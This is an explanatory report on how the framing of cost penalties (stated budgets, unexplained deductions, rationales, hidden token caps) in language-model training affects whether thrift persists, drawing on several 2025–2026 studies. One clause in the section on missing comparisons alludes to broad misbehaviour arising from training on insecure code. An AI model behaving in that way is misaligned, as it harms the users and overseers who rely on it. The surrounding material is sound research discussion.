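# How the framing of cost penalties during training shapes what AI models learn

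## Three ways to charge a model for what it uses

Large language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing time that costs money. When a model works as an agent, each call to a tool such as a search engine or code interpreter also adds fees and delays. Developers therefore train many models with a cost penalty, which is any part of the training signal that lowers the model's reward when it uses more of a resource. The framing of the penalty is what developers choose to tell the model during training about the penalty and the reason for it.

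A search agent that answers factual questions might be allowed up to three searches per question. Its developers deduct points for each search and can present this penalty in three ways. With a stated budget, the prompt gives a search limit or the penalty per search, so the model can read "each search costs 0.16 points" before it acts. With an unexplained deduction, the prompt contains only the question and a description of the search tool, and the agent loses the points anyway. A rationale gives a reason to search less that appeals to values or consequences, such as that other people share the search server and wait longer when it is busy. Developers can put a rationale in the training prompt, in documents the model trains on, or in the example responses it imitates.

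All three agents might behave alike throughout training, so they need to be compared afterwards in a silent setting, where searches cost nothing and the prompt does not mention cost. If an agent still limits its searches there, the restraint it learned in training has generalized beyond the training conditions.

Real systems can blur the categories. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *MASH*, trained a search agent with what they call a pay-per-search reward but left the penalty out of the prompt, which makes it an unexplained deduction. Yet the same prompt told the model to "make every search call count", a mild request to search sparingly that mentioned no penalty and gave no reason. By contrast, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, clearly disclose the penalty to their assistant, which receives cost coefficients as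 an input and adjusts its behaviour to them.

### The reward

In its simplest form the reward for one attempt at a task is

$$R = T - p\,u,$$

where $T$ is the task score (say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), $u$ is the amount of the resource used, and $p$ is the price per unit. If a search costs 0.16, a right answer after two searches earns 0.68 and a wrong answer after two searches earns −0.32.

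Many published methods are variations on this. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote a range of length penalties as one formula, a correctness term plus a weighted length term, and showed what each method uses for those terms. Cutting responses off at a maximum length amounts to giving every overlong response the score of a wrong one. A method called L1 subtracts an amount proportional to the gap between the response's length and a target. Liu and colleagues' proposed step reward adds 0.5 to correct responses under a target length, which is equivalent to penalizing longer correct ones.

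Search penalties vary in the same way. Gul and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty. In one version, a correct answer earns $\lambda^{m-n}$, where $m$ is the number of searches it took and $n$ is the fewest taken by any correct attempt at the same question. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, each extra search halves the reward. *SAAS* (2026) describes deducting a penalty for each search when the model can answer the question without searching. For other questions, it penalizes only the searches beyond the fewest that sufficed.

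These formulas don't include framing. Both a cut-off and L1 use a target length, but L1 puts the target in the instructions and a cut-off doesn't have to. Two training runs can therefore have the same reward function but differ in the instructions they give the model.

### How the charge gets into the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses, without using a reward. To make a model frugal, developers train it on frugal responses, which makes it more likely to produce similar text.

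In reinforcement learning (RL), a model generates responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common algorithm in the cost experiments is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 and each search deducts 0.16, three correct attempts that use one, two and three searches earn 0.84, 0.68 and 0.52, with an average of 0.68. Training then makes the one-search attempt more likely and the three-search attempt less likely, although both were correct. If the deduction isn't explained to the model, it affects the model only through these changes in likelihood, because the model never reads the number.

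Training is on-policy when the model learns from responses it wrote itself. RL is normally on-policy, while SFT may or may not be. Gul and colleagues first trained a small model off-policy, fine-tuning it on 1,000 worked examples per dataset from a larger model, with the number of searches in each example picked at random between zero and two. They then ran on-policy RL with a penalty for searching. The model learned to vary how often it searched during fine-tuning, and then learned during RL when a search was worthwhile.

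Two further techniques, both relevant to framing, change the prompt between stages. Context distillation generates responses with an instruction in the prompt, then trains the model on those responses with the instruction removed. A developer might ask for terse answers, then delete the request and train on the answers, so that the model learns to be terse without being asked. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a related idea to reasoning length. A teacher model scores the student's own responses under a "light-thinking" context and a contrasting one, and training reinforces the continuations that score higher under the first. This shortens the student's responses.

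Inoculation prompting, by contrast, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted trait, to make the trait weaker once the instruction is removed. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts also contained the line "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model, tested without that line, answered in English but still often used capitals. Training had apparently tied the Spanish to the instruction. The trait may still be present in the model, since *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that some prompts bring an inoculated behaviour back.

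A developer who instructs a model to "use as few searches as you can" is asking for the same trait that a search penalty trains. Whether thrift behaves like Spanish has to be tested, but if it does, an agent trained with this instruction could end up less thrifty once the instruction is removed than an agent trained with the penalty alone.

### A worked example

Suppose the search agent answers correctly 50% of the time with no searches, 75% with one, 85% with two and 90% with three. Half of its training episodes charge 0.16 per search and the other half charge nothing, but the questions themselves don't show which half an episode belongs to.

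| Searches | Success rate | Expected reward, charged | Expected reward, free | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | **0.59** | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.85 | **0.69** |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.42 | **0.90** | 0.66 |

If the prompt includes the penalty for searching, the agent can treat the two kinds of episode differently. Its best policy, the behaviour that earns the most reward on average, is to search once when each search carries a penalty of 0.16 and three times when there is no penalty. This earns 0.59 in the half of episodes with a penalty and 0.90 in the other half, for an average of 0.745.

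If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for searching, the agent has to behave the same way whether or not searches are penalized. The penalty averages 0.08 per search, so the agent does best by searching twice every time, for an average reward of 0.69. This is too many searches when they are penalized and too few when they are free, since a third free search would have raised its success rate from 85% to 90%.

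The rule behind the table is to keep searching as long as the next search adds more to the success rate than the charge deducts. The first search adds 0.25, the second 0.10 and the third 0.05. How much an unexplained deduction restrains the agent therefore depends on both the size of the charge and how often it applies. If only a quarter of the episodes carried the charge, the average charge would be 0.04 and the best policy would be three searches in every episode, with no restraint. If three quarters carried it, the average would be 0.12 and the agent should stop after one search, even in the episodes where searching is free.

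Gul and colleagues prove a version of this rule for their own reward: the best policy answers from memory exactly when its expected accuracy without searching is higher than the highest expected reward from searching. But training does not always find the best policy. When they replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the right answer, every run learned within 50 steps to ask for help every time, although answering known questions from memory would have earned more. The opposite happened on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. When they skipped the fine-tuning stage and used their harshest penalty, the model stopped searching entirely, and its accuracy was about 27% instead of 53%. The table therefore shows the policy that training rewards most, but a real agent may not learn it.

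### What the reward leaves open

A model can condition on a stated cost, and in the example doing so adds 0.055 to the reward per episode, but a model that is told the cost may not use it. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) trained a coding agent to load data files whose format it had to guess or test. Each test and each run of the code reduced the final reward by a known factor, and the relative cost of the two varied across four levels. After RL, the agent ran a test before its first attempt at the code in every case, whatever the costs. It varied its approach with the relative cost only when it was also given estimated probabilities for each file format. This makes sense because knowing the cost of a test is of little use to an agent that cannot judge how much the test would help.

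A limit stated in the prompt also needs a penalty in the reward. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that an agent whose reward ignored the budget in its prompt used about the same amount whatever the budget was.

Now put the search agent in the silent setting. For the agent with the unexplained deduction, this looks just like training. The prompt never mentioned cost before and does not mention it now, so two searches per question is the natural forecast, and it requires no theory about how models extend what they have learned beyond the ordinary assumption that habits carry over to new questions. (Experiments with an undisclosed cap on response length have found carry-over of this kind.)

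The agent trained with stated prices has never seen a prompt without a price line, because every training prompt stated either a price of 0.16 or that searches were free. Given such a prompt, one possible agent assumes searches are free and makes three. Another assumes they are charged and makes one, and a third does whatever it did before training. All three earn 0.745 in training, so the reward cannot favour one over another. The outcome must depend on something else, perhaps the model's earlier habits or how closely the new prompt resembles one of the two kinds it knows. A developer who wants a particular behaviour could include prompts without a price line in training and reward that behaviour there.

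A rationale adds no information about reward. If the sentence about the shared server appears in every training prompt, charged and free alike, the table stays the same and the best policy is still two searches. (If developers attached the sentence only to the charged episodes, it would reveal the price and so work as a stated price.) Any lasting difference a rationale makes must therefore come from how training generalises, that is, from which of several equally well-rewarded habits the model learns.

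A model trained with a reason for thrift might become thrifty in general, even where there is no penalty. Or it might tie its restraint to the reason, and so have no cause to hold back when the prompt doesn't mention a busy server. The wording probably matters, since "waste is bad" applies to more situations than "this server is busy". A rationale can also alter training indirectly, because the prompt affects which attempts the model makes and RL can only reinforce attempts that occur. An agent that reads about the busy server may search less from the first step, lose fewer points, and so be pushed less strongly toward restraint. These effects can't be predicted from the reward function alone, so the question needs experiments.

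### Restraint that lasts, or restraint on request

People who train models with cost penalties want different, sometimes opposite, things to happen in the silent setting.

For one group, the whole purpose is restraint that lasts after training. Liu and colleagues start from reasoning models that spend thousands of tokens on elementary problems, and they want to make them permanently briefer, without users having to ask. One of their methods cut token use on a competition mathematics test by 63% while accuracy rose by 6.1 points. Gul and colleagues depend even more on the restraint lasting. After training, they remove the search tool and treat any attempt to search as a sign that the model cannot answer from memory. This works only if the model has learned to search selectively and continues to do so when searches are no longer penalized. With their strictest penalty, the model answered 36%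 of questions from memory on a set of real search-engine queries, and its accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than that of a baseline that always searched once.

Others want a model that searches little when told to and more when allowed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, object that agents trained with search penalties alone have no explicit budget interface, and so cannot adjust when a deployment allows more searching. On this view, restraint that persists after the limit is loosened is a defect. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), for example, which studies agents that work with images and text, a reward that multiplied the score by 0.9 whenever the agent used a tool produced a "tool-shy" policy that searched too little on questions that needed outside knowledge.

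The disagreement is partly about what a model should assume when a prompt doesn't mention a charge. Even if using a resource doesn't lower the score, somebody still pays for the electricity and a user may be waiting. A developer who expects most such prompts to come from people with ordinary questions and limited patience has good reason to hope that restraint persists. For a research tool working overnight on a hard problem, the five extra points of success are worth the third search. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026), which studies the undisclosed length cap, calls its lasting effect "neither always good nor always bad": harmful where hard problems need long reasoning, useful where the model overthinks. Whether a framing that makes restraint persist is a success therefore depends on how the model will be used, and an experiment can measure only how much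 of the restraint persists.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would train the same model on the same reward under each of three framings (a stated budget, an unexplained deduction and a rationale), then count its searches or tokens when the prompt doesn't mention cost. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this for cost penalties. The nearest studies keep the framing fixed and vary the penalty. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven reward functions, always with a budget in the prompt. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) compared a fixed token budget, shared among several problems, with explicit length penalties, which changed the penalty itself. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that telling the model its budget during training might prevent the lasting effect of a cap, but they leave the test to future work.

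Comparing results from separate papers is a poor way to isolate the effect of framing, because the models, tasks and penalties all differ, and the form of a penalty can matter far more than its framing. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, both explicit length penalties drove accuracy to zero. When an agent collapses like this, we can't tell what a sentence in its prompt would have changed.

The evidence on framing is therefore partly indirect. Experiments on limiting token and search use have tested both undisclosed and stated limits, but mostly in separate studies. The experiments that change only the training context concern other traits, such as answering in Spanish or the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on insecure code. Applying their results to thrift is an inference, and thrift could be a different sort of trait, since a model can use more or fewer resources on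 almost every task.

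## Limits the model is never told about

Most reinforcement learning on reasoning problems already includes an unexplained penalty, even when developers aren't trying to make the model use fewer tokens. It comes from the rollout cap, the maximum number of tokens a model may generate in one training attempt. Developers set the cap to save computing time, and the prompt usually doesn't mention it. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained small reasoning models under such caps and then tested them with much higher limits, which comes close to isolating the lasting effects of an undisclosed limit.

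### How a cap acts as a penalty

In their training runs, a finished correct answer scored 1. A wrong answer scored 0, and so did an attempt that hit the cap before it reached an answer. In the notation of the reward $R = T - p\,u$, tokens are free up to the cap $B$, and the next token costs everything:

$$R = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } u \le B,\\ 0 & \text{if } u > B.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem under a cap of 8,000 tokens. Two take a short route and finish correctly after 6,000 tokens. The other six hit the cap before finishing, though four of them would have reached the right answer by token 20,000. The two correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. GRPO then makes the two short attempts more likely and all six long ones less likely, including the four that would have succeeded.

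How much pressure a cap creates depends on how long the model's answers would otherwise be. Zavidnyi and colleagues deliberately chose caps well below that length. On AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B never finished within 4,000 tokens (4k), and it failed to finish within 8k on 95% of attempts.

### Better at the cap, worse above it

The main experiment used three small open models: Qwen3.5-4B with caps of 4k and 8k, and Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B with caps of 1k and 2k. Each trained for 300 steps on competition mathematics, and the researchers repeated every condition with three random seeds, for 18 runs in all. They then gave the models the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 under a range of token limits. For Qwen, the percentages of correct answers were:

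| Tokens allowed in the test | Before training | After training with a 4k cap | After training with an 8k cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 0.0 | 17.2 | 1.3 |
| 4k | 1.1 | 35.9 | 24.3 |
| 8k | 7.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| 16k | 38.9 | 47.6 | 53.7 |
| 32k | 65.6 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| 64k | 78.3 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| *Mean length at 64k* | *27.3k* | *5.0k* | *6.2k* |

When both models are limited to 4k tokens, the model trained with a 4k cap scores 34.8 points higher than its base model, the version before this training. When both can use 64k, it scores 30.2 points lower, using about 5k tokens on average while the base model uses 27k. A developer who tested only at the training cap would see the large improvement but miss the loss.

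All 18 runs showed the same reversal. Gemma and Nemotron gained between 11 and 23 points at their caps and lost between 13 and 25 when allowed 16k tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this pattern budget internalization. The base model keeps using extra tokens and improving, while the trained model's length and accuracy level off soon after the cap. This also follows from the averaging argument when the model cannot see the penalty, because a test prompt with a 64k limit looks the same to it as a training prompt with a 4k limit.

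The models don't seem to have learned the cap as a number, though. Qwen trained at 4k still ran past 4k on 22% of its AIME attempts, and doubling its cap lengthened its average answer by only a quarter. The researchers say they can't tell from their measurements whether a model represents the cap or has shifted towards the kind of answer that succeeded during training. The Qwen figures fit a shift in habits better, although Gemma and Nemotron did end up with average lengths very close to their caps.

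The effect also occurs without mathematics training. The researchers trained each model once on program-generated puzzles of 104 kinds and again tested it on AIME. Qwen gained 31.1 points at 4k and lost 25.0 at 64k. Nemotron's result is more worrying for a developer because it shows that the loss can occur without the usual gain. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its 2k cap and still lost 10.6 at 16k.

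### Which part of the training is responsible

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues retrained Qwen with an 8k cap and changed one thing at a time. They also tried supervised fine-tuning in place of RL. The table gives the change in AIME accuracy from the base model, in percentage points.

| Training | At 8k | At 64k |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL run | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems | +11.6 | −6.8 |
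| Harder problems | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Soft penalty just below the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Unfinished attempts left out of the update | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Forced answer at the cap | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| No division by response length | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak anchoring to the base model | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Strong anchoring to the base model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| SFT on naturally short answers | −1.4 | +4.3 |
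| SFT on artificially cut answers | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Each row is a single run, and most of the underlying scores have a margin of error of around ten points. So gaps of five or six points between rows mean little, but several gaps are much bigger.

**Easier data.** The easier problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the base model overran 8k on 24% of them, compared with 79% of the standard training problems. Both the gain and the loss shrank. The harder set, where 99% of attempts overran, gave roughly the standard result. So the effect depends on how often the cap interrupts the model, at least up to a point.

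This variant used a soft overlength penalty, which deducted a gradually increasing amount, up to one full point, over the last 512 tokens before the cap. The model gets some warning of the cap through the reward, but still none in the prompt. The penalty did not reduce the loss at 64k.

**Leaving out unfinished attempts.** Here the researchers removed interrupted attempts from the update, so these no longer counted against the model. The model still lost 19.1 points, probably because only answers short enough to finish could earn a reward, which meant that training still reinforced only short reasoning. Apparently, a cap can shorten a model's reasoning even when training does not directly penalize long attempts.

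**Forced answers.** When an attempt hit the cap, the system closed the reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to state an answer. Long attempts could now earn the reward. This nearly removed the loss at 64k but also removed the gain at 8k, leaving the model about where it had started.

Length normalization in standard GRPO divides each response's update by the response's length, which strengthens the push towards short correct answers and weakens the push away from long wrong ones. Dividing by a constant instead changed almost nothing, although length normalization had seemed a plausible cause.

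Developers can anchor a model by adding a penalty for drifting from the base model's output probabilities. A weak penalty had no visible effect. One ten times stronger cut the loss to 8.6 points but also cut the gain to 23.2, so it moved the model along the same trade-off.

**Cut and natural answers.** The last comparison is the most informative about framing because it involves no reward. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on its own correct answers, each at most about 4k tokens long. In one run, the answers had ended naturally within that length. In the other, the researchers took longer attempts, cut the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, prompted for an answer and kept the correct ones. Training on the natural answers left the model's long reasoning intact, while training on the cut ones produced the largest loss in the table. The two sets had the same length limit and the same share of correct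 answers, but differed in whether the reasoning had ended naturally or been cut off.

Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that internalization appears whenever the training signal enforces a budget, in RL or in SFT. This is in some tension with the run that left out unfinished attempts, which also reinforced only answers that had ended by themselves. Repetition may explain the discrepancy, since SFT on short answers selects once, from the base model's output, while RL selects at every step, each time from a model that has already become a little briefer. No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of repetition.

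None of the variants kept the full gain at 8k together with the base model's accuracy at 64k.

### A lost ability or a learned economy

If the capped model still has its old ability and just tends to stop early, making it continue should restore its accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this on the Qwen model trained at 4k. They deleted its final answer and the marker that closed its reasoning, appended the word "Wait", and let it continue. They did this up to four times per problem, within a limit of 64k.

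Accuracy did not change on AIME at 64k. It rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers take this as a sign that training compressed the reasoning and did not just teach the model to stop early.

That reading is reasonable, but the test is weaker than it looks. The interventions added only about 2,600 tokens per AIME problem, while the gap to the base model was more than 22,000, and the model wrapped up soon after each "Wait". So the experiment rules out only the simplest version of the preference account, in which the model already has the rest of a good solution and just doesn't write it. It can't show what would happen if the model kept reasoning for 27,000 tokens, because the model never did. Continuing from a finished wrong argument may also be a poor substitute for an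 unhurried search from the start.

The researchers also tried the opposite intervention, forcing the untrained Qwen to answer at around 4k tokens. Its accuracy on the science questions rose from 4% to 60%, close to the capped model's 67% at 4k, so most of the capped model's apparent advantage there came from finishing in time. On AIME, forcing an answer raised the untrained model's accuracy only from 0.6% to 9.4%, far below the capped model's 36%. Training had taught Qwen to solve those problems in fewer tokens, which a preference for brevity alone wouldn't do.

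A better test would resume training with a large cap and measure how quickly long reasoning returns. If it returned within a few steps, the model had probably kept the ability all along. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hints at this. It retested a range of published models under one protocol, including DeepScaleR-Preview, whose developers had raised the cap in stages from 8k to 24k tokens. The model averaged 9.4k tokens on AIME 2024, more than its first cap allowed, and answered 40% correctly, against 30% for its base model. An early cap evidently doesn't permanently limit a model's length, but nobody measured what this model had lost before its developers raised the cap.

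Users might be able to override a preference with a sentence in the prompt, but if the reasoning itself has changed, they would need another model.

### Stating the budget at test time

A sentence stating a token budget has very little effect on models that haven't been trained on such statements. In an appendix, Zavidnyi and colleagues inserted "You have a N-token reasoning budget" at the start of the model's reasoning, where N was either 4k or 16k. The real limit was 64k in both cases. The untrained Qwen shortened its average AIME answer from 27.3k to 23.4k tokens whether the sentence stated 4k or 16k, and its accuracy barely changed. Moving the sentence to the user's message or the system prompt made only a marginal difference.

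The researchers infer that stating the budget can't reliably undo internalization. But they tested only statements of small budgets. They didn't tell a capped model that it had 64k tokens available, as a user with a hard problem would want to. Stated budgets made little difference to the base model, so this is unlikely to work, but it remains possible.

The same appendix comes close to a comparison of framings. Separate models trained with a truthful 4k statement in every prompt stayed brief when the statement was missing, at 5.6k tokens and 52.2% correct, much like those that were never told. (The statement never varied, so training gave these models no reason to treat its absence as a sign of more room.)

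### Brevity learned on mathematics appears elsewhere

Training with a cap also shortens answers in subjects the training didn't cover. After mathematics training with an 8k cap, Qwen's average answer to a science question fell from 11.2k tokens to 4.6k, and its average answer to a programming problem fell from 38.3k to 8.3k. Its accuracy at 64k fell by only 2.2 points in science and 1.0 in programming. With a 4k cap, it lost about nine points in each. Nemotron, trained with a 2k cap, gained four points on the science questions.

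The shorter reasoning therefore carried over to more tasks than the loss in performance did. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need less extended reasoning, and that the base model was therefore wasting many of its tokens. The programming result calls for some caution because the base model failed to finish 45% of those attempts even with 64k tokens, so its score there probably understates what it could do with more.

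Other ways of shortening answers spread too. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 13,000 mathematics problems with an explicit penalty on whatever the model wrote after first reaching the correct answer. For a correct response the penalty was

$$\frac{L(y) - L(y_{\text{first}})}{L(y)},$$

where $L(y)$ is the length of the whole response and $L(y_{\text{first}})$ the length up to the first correct answer. If the answer comes at token 3,000 and the model keeps checking until token 4,000, it loses a quarter of a point. A wrong response loses nothing for its length. Before this stage, the model also went through SFT, in one version on responses with the closing summary removed.

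Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) did not use RL in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*. They sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem, kept the problems on which all 16 were right, and trained the model to prefer the shortest answer over the longest. About 800 examples were enough. Wu and colleagues used RL and intervened only when every attempt at a problem was correct. In those cases, they cut short any attempt longer than the group's average length plus three standard deviations, so that it could lose its reward.

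| Training on mathematics only | Test | Mean tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Qwen3-8B | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 7,284 → 4,931 | 55.5 → 58.5 |
| | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 1,130 → 620 | 83.5 → 84.2 |
| | Long documents (LongBench v2) | 2,980 → 2,559 | 39.7 → 37.6 |
| Hong and colleagues, 7B model | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 9,237 → 4,301 | 49.0 → 52.5 |
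| | General knowledge (MMLU) | 1,858 → 835 | 65.3 → 64.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, 1.5B model, 8k cap | General knowledge (MMLU) | 2,814 → 1,709 | 49.3 → 49.7 |
| | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 13,706 → 6,903 | 16.4 → 22.6 |

The amount of shortening varies a good deal. *Correct, Concise and Complete* shortened programming and long-document answers much less than mathematical ones, and attributed the difference to the training data. Hong and colleagues cut answers to everyday-language puzzles by up to 80%. On one standard set of open-ended chat prompts, Wu and colleagues' 1.5B model went from about 9,500 to 2,800 tokens per response.

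Wu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why changes in answer length spread to other problems. During ordinary RL, answers became longer even on problems the model already solved every time. GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, because all attempts earn the same reward. Instead, training on hard problems made the model generally more likely to write words such as "wait" and "however", which open another round of checking, and this tendency then appeared on easy problems too. A tendency to omit these words could spread in the same way, from mathematics to chemistry or chat.

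Their results suggest one limit to the spread. They tested a Qwen3-4B model, trained with their method, on tasks that require calls to external tools. Its responses became about a fifth shorter, but it still took an average of 3.03 steps per task, so using fewer tokens did not lead it to take fewer actions. This is thin evidence, since there may have been little to trim from about three steps, but it bears on whether a model learns to be economical in general or something much narrower.

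Wu and colleagues credit their method with a systemic change in the model, though it affected fewer than 0.5% of responses. Their ablation suggests that the cap played a larger role. The 1.5B model averaged 15,498 tokens on AIME 2024 before training and 5,151 after it. Without the special cuts that give the method its name, but with the same 8k cap and the rest of the recipe, it averaged 6,879. Most of the shortening therefore happened without those cuts.

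The same experiments show that a tight cap doesn't always reduce accuracy. With up to 32k tokens allowed in the test, the 1.5B model improved from 30.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2024. A 32B model trained with a 4k cap fell from 72.4% to 65.3%. A cap may reduce accuracy most when the base model already made good use of long reasoning, as Qwen3.5-4B did in Zavidnyi and colleagues' tests, but the training recipes differ in too many other ways to be sure.

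Any harm from such a limit may also be hard to notice. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* that a larger token budget in RL can keep improving accuracy on other mathematical topics after accuracy on the training topics has levelled off.

### Caps compared with explicit deductions

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* argues strongly for limiting tokens rather than penalizing each one. Its method gives the model several problems at once under a shared limit, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems, and rewards only correct and properly formatted answers. There is no penalty for tokens used within the limit, but a long solution to the first problem leaves less room for the third. The model is never prompted to be efficient. The trained models were still briefer when given single problems, with a 1.5B model using 40% to 63% fewer tokens across five mathematics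 benchmarks and a 4B model using 16% to 32% fewer. The 4B model's accuracy rose on all five, and the 1.5B model's rose on three and fell on two.

For comparison, the researchers added an explicit penalty equal to the response's length divided by the maximum length. Accuracy had a weight of 2 in one run and 5 in another, while the length penalty had a weight of 1. In both runs, the model collapsed into giving truncated, useless answers.

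The researchers blame a conflict between the two parts of the reward, in which each token lowers the reward even when the solution needs it. The size of the penalty doesn't explain the result. A correct answer of the maximum length would still have earned 2 − 1 = 1 point in the first run and 5 − 1 = 4 in the second, before any reward for format, while an empty answer earned nothing. Giving up was therefore far from the best policy for problems the model could solve.

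GRPO's comparisons within a group probably made that conflict worse. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, only the penalty makes their rewards differ, so training reinforces the shortest wrong attempts. As answers shrink, more of them fail, and more groups contain only wrong attempts.

The paper concludes that limits are fundamentally superior to penalties, which is more than two runs with one formula can support. Several penalties have trained without collapsing, including the soft overlength penalty in Zavidnyi and colleagues' ablations and the length rewards of Liu and colleagues. *Correct, Concise and Complete* compared caps and penalties on the same model, Qwen3-8B:

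| Method | Mean tokens, seven benchmarks | Mean accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8,298 | 69.9 | 68.5 |
| Cap of 8k | 6,337 | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Cap of 8k, then 4k | 5,434 | 66.9 | 55.5 |
| Penalty rising from 8k to a 10k cap | 5,954 | 67.6 | 58.9 |
| Penalty relative to the group's shortest and longest answers | 4,583 | 64.8 | 50.2 |
| SFT, then penalty after the first correct answer | 5,925 | 68.7 | 62.4 |

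Neither kind of penalty is better in every case. Shorter answers mostly go with lower accuracy, whichever method produced them. Accuracy falls most on AIME 2025, where the base model's answers are longest. The penalty on text after the first correct answer does somewhat better than the rising penalty at almost the same length, although its extra SFT stage may explain part of the difference. The RL stage lasted only 50 steps, so a slow collapse might not have had time to appear.

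Limits can fail as well. When Wu and colleagues lowered their cut-off from three standard deviations above the average to two or one, training collapsed, even though they were cutting responses rather than penalizing each token. Like the penalty in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, their working version doesn't penalize the model for thinking at length about a problem it gets wrong. By contrast, the penalty under which training collapsed in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* applied to every token of every response, so a model could improve its score on a hard problem by giving up sooner.

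## Budgets written into the prompt

Developers can avoid a hidden limit by writing the budget into the prompt and varying it, so that the model has a reason to answer briefly in some cases and at length in others. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) introduced this approach for reasoning models trained with RL. Later systems apply the same idea to searches and other tool calls. Almost all of these systems always give the model a budget, in both training and testing, which leaves open how they would behave without one.

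### A target length in every prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the small mathematics model whose developers had raised its rollout cap in stages to 24k tokens. They took 40,000 mathematics problems and added the sentence "Think for n tokens" to each, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. In the exact version of the method, the reward is

$$R_{\text{exact}} = c - \alpha\,|N - L|,$$

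where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $N$ is the target and $L$ is the length of the response. They set $\alpha$ to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3 points.

After 700 steps of this, they trained a second version for another 120 steps to treat the number as a maximum:

$$R_{\text{max}} = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(N - L) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

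The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here is what the two formulas give for a target of 1,000 tokens, assuming the same $\alpha$ in both:

| Length of response | Exact, correct | Exact, wrong | Maximum, correct | Maximum, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |

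The exact version penalizes extra length only above the target. Below the target, longer responses get a higher reward even if the model already has the answer, so this training teaches the model to control length but gives it no general reason to be brief.

The maximum version does reward brevity beyond what the limit requires. A correct answer of 500 tokens earns 0.15 more than one of 1,000, even when both are within the limit. The prompt states the limit but doesn't mention that unused tokens earn reward, so the model trains with a stated budget and an unexplained deduction for length. This matters for the silent setting because the deduction favours shorter correct answers at almost any limit, so a general habit of brevity would have earned reward throughout training.

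On mathematics, L1's average length was within about 3% of the target, whether the prompt asked for 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens. This average covers a whole test set, so answers that run long offset answers that run short. The length control carried over loosely to subjects outside the training data (graduate-level science, law school admission questions and general knowledge), where the error grew to between 20% and 40%. The largest misses came at high targets on tasks like general knowledge, where a model has little to gain from thinking for 3,600 tokens. Accuracy still tended to rise with the target on all three subjects, though less clearly on general knowledge.

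L1 lost little accuracy in gaining this control. The exact version scored about one point below the same model trained with a 4k-token cap and no targets, and the maximum version matched that model. At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than S1, a method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts "Wait" to prolong it. L1 had learned to fit a whole solution within the target, while S1 often cut one off halfway.

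Aggarwal and Welleck appended a length target to every test prompt, so they did not test what L1 does without one. The model might still give short answers because it learned to be brief in general. It might also return to its old length, if training tied short answers to the sentence stating the target, much as inoculation prompting ties a trait to an instruction. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because rollouts were capped at 4k tokens throughout training, and the cap alone could have shortened the answers through budget internalization.

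### A stated budget with nothing behind it

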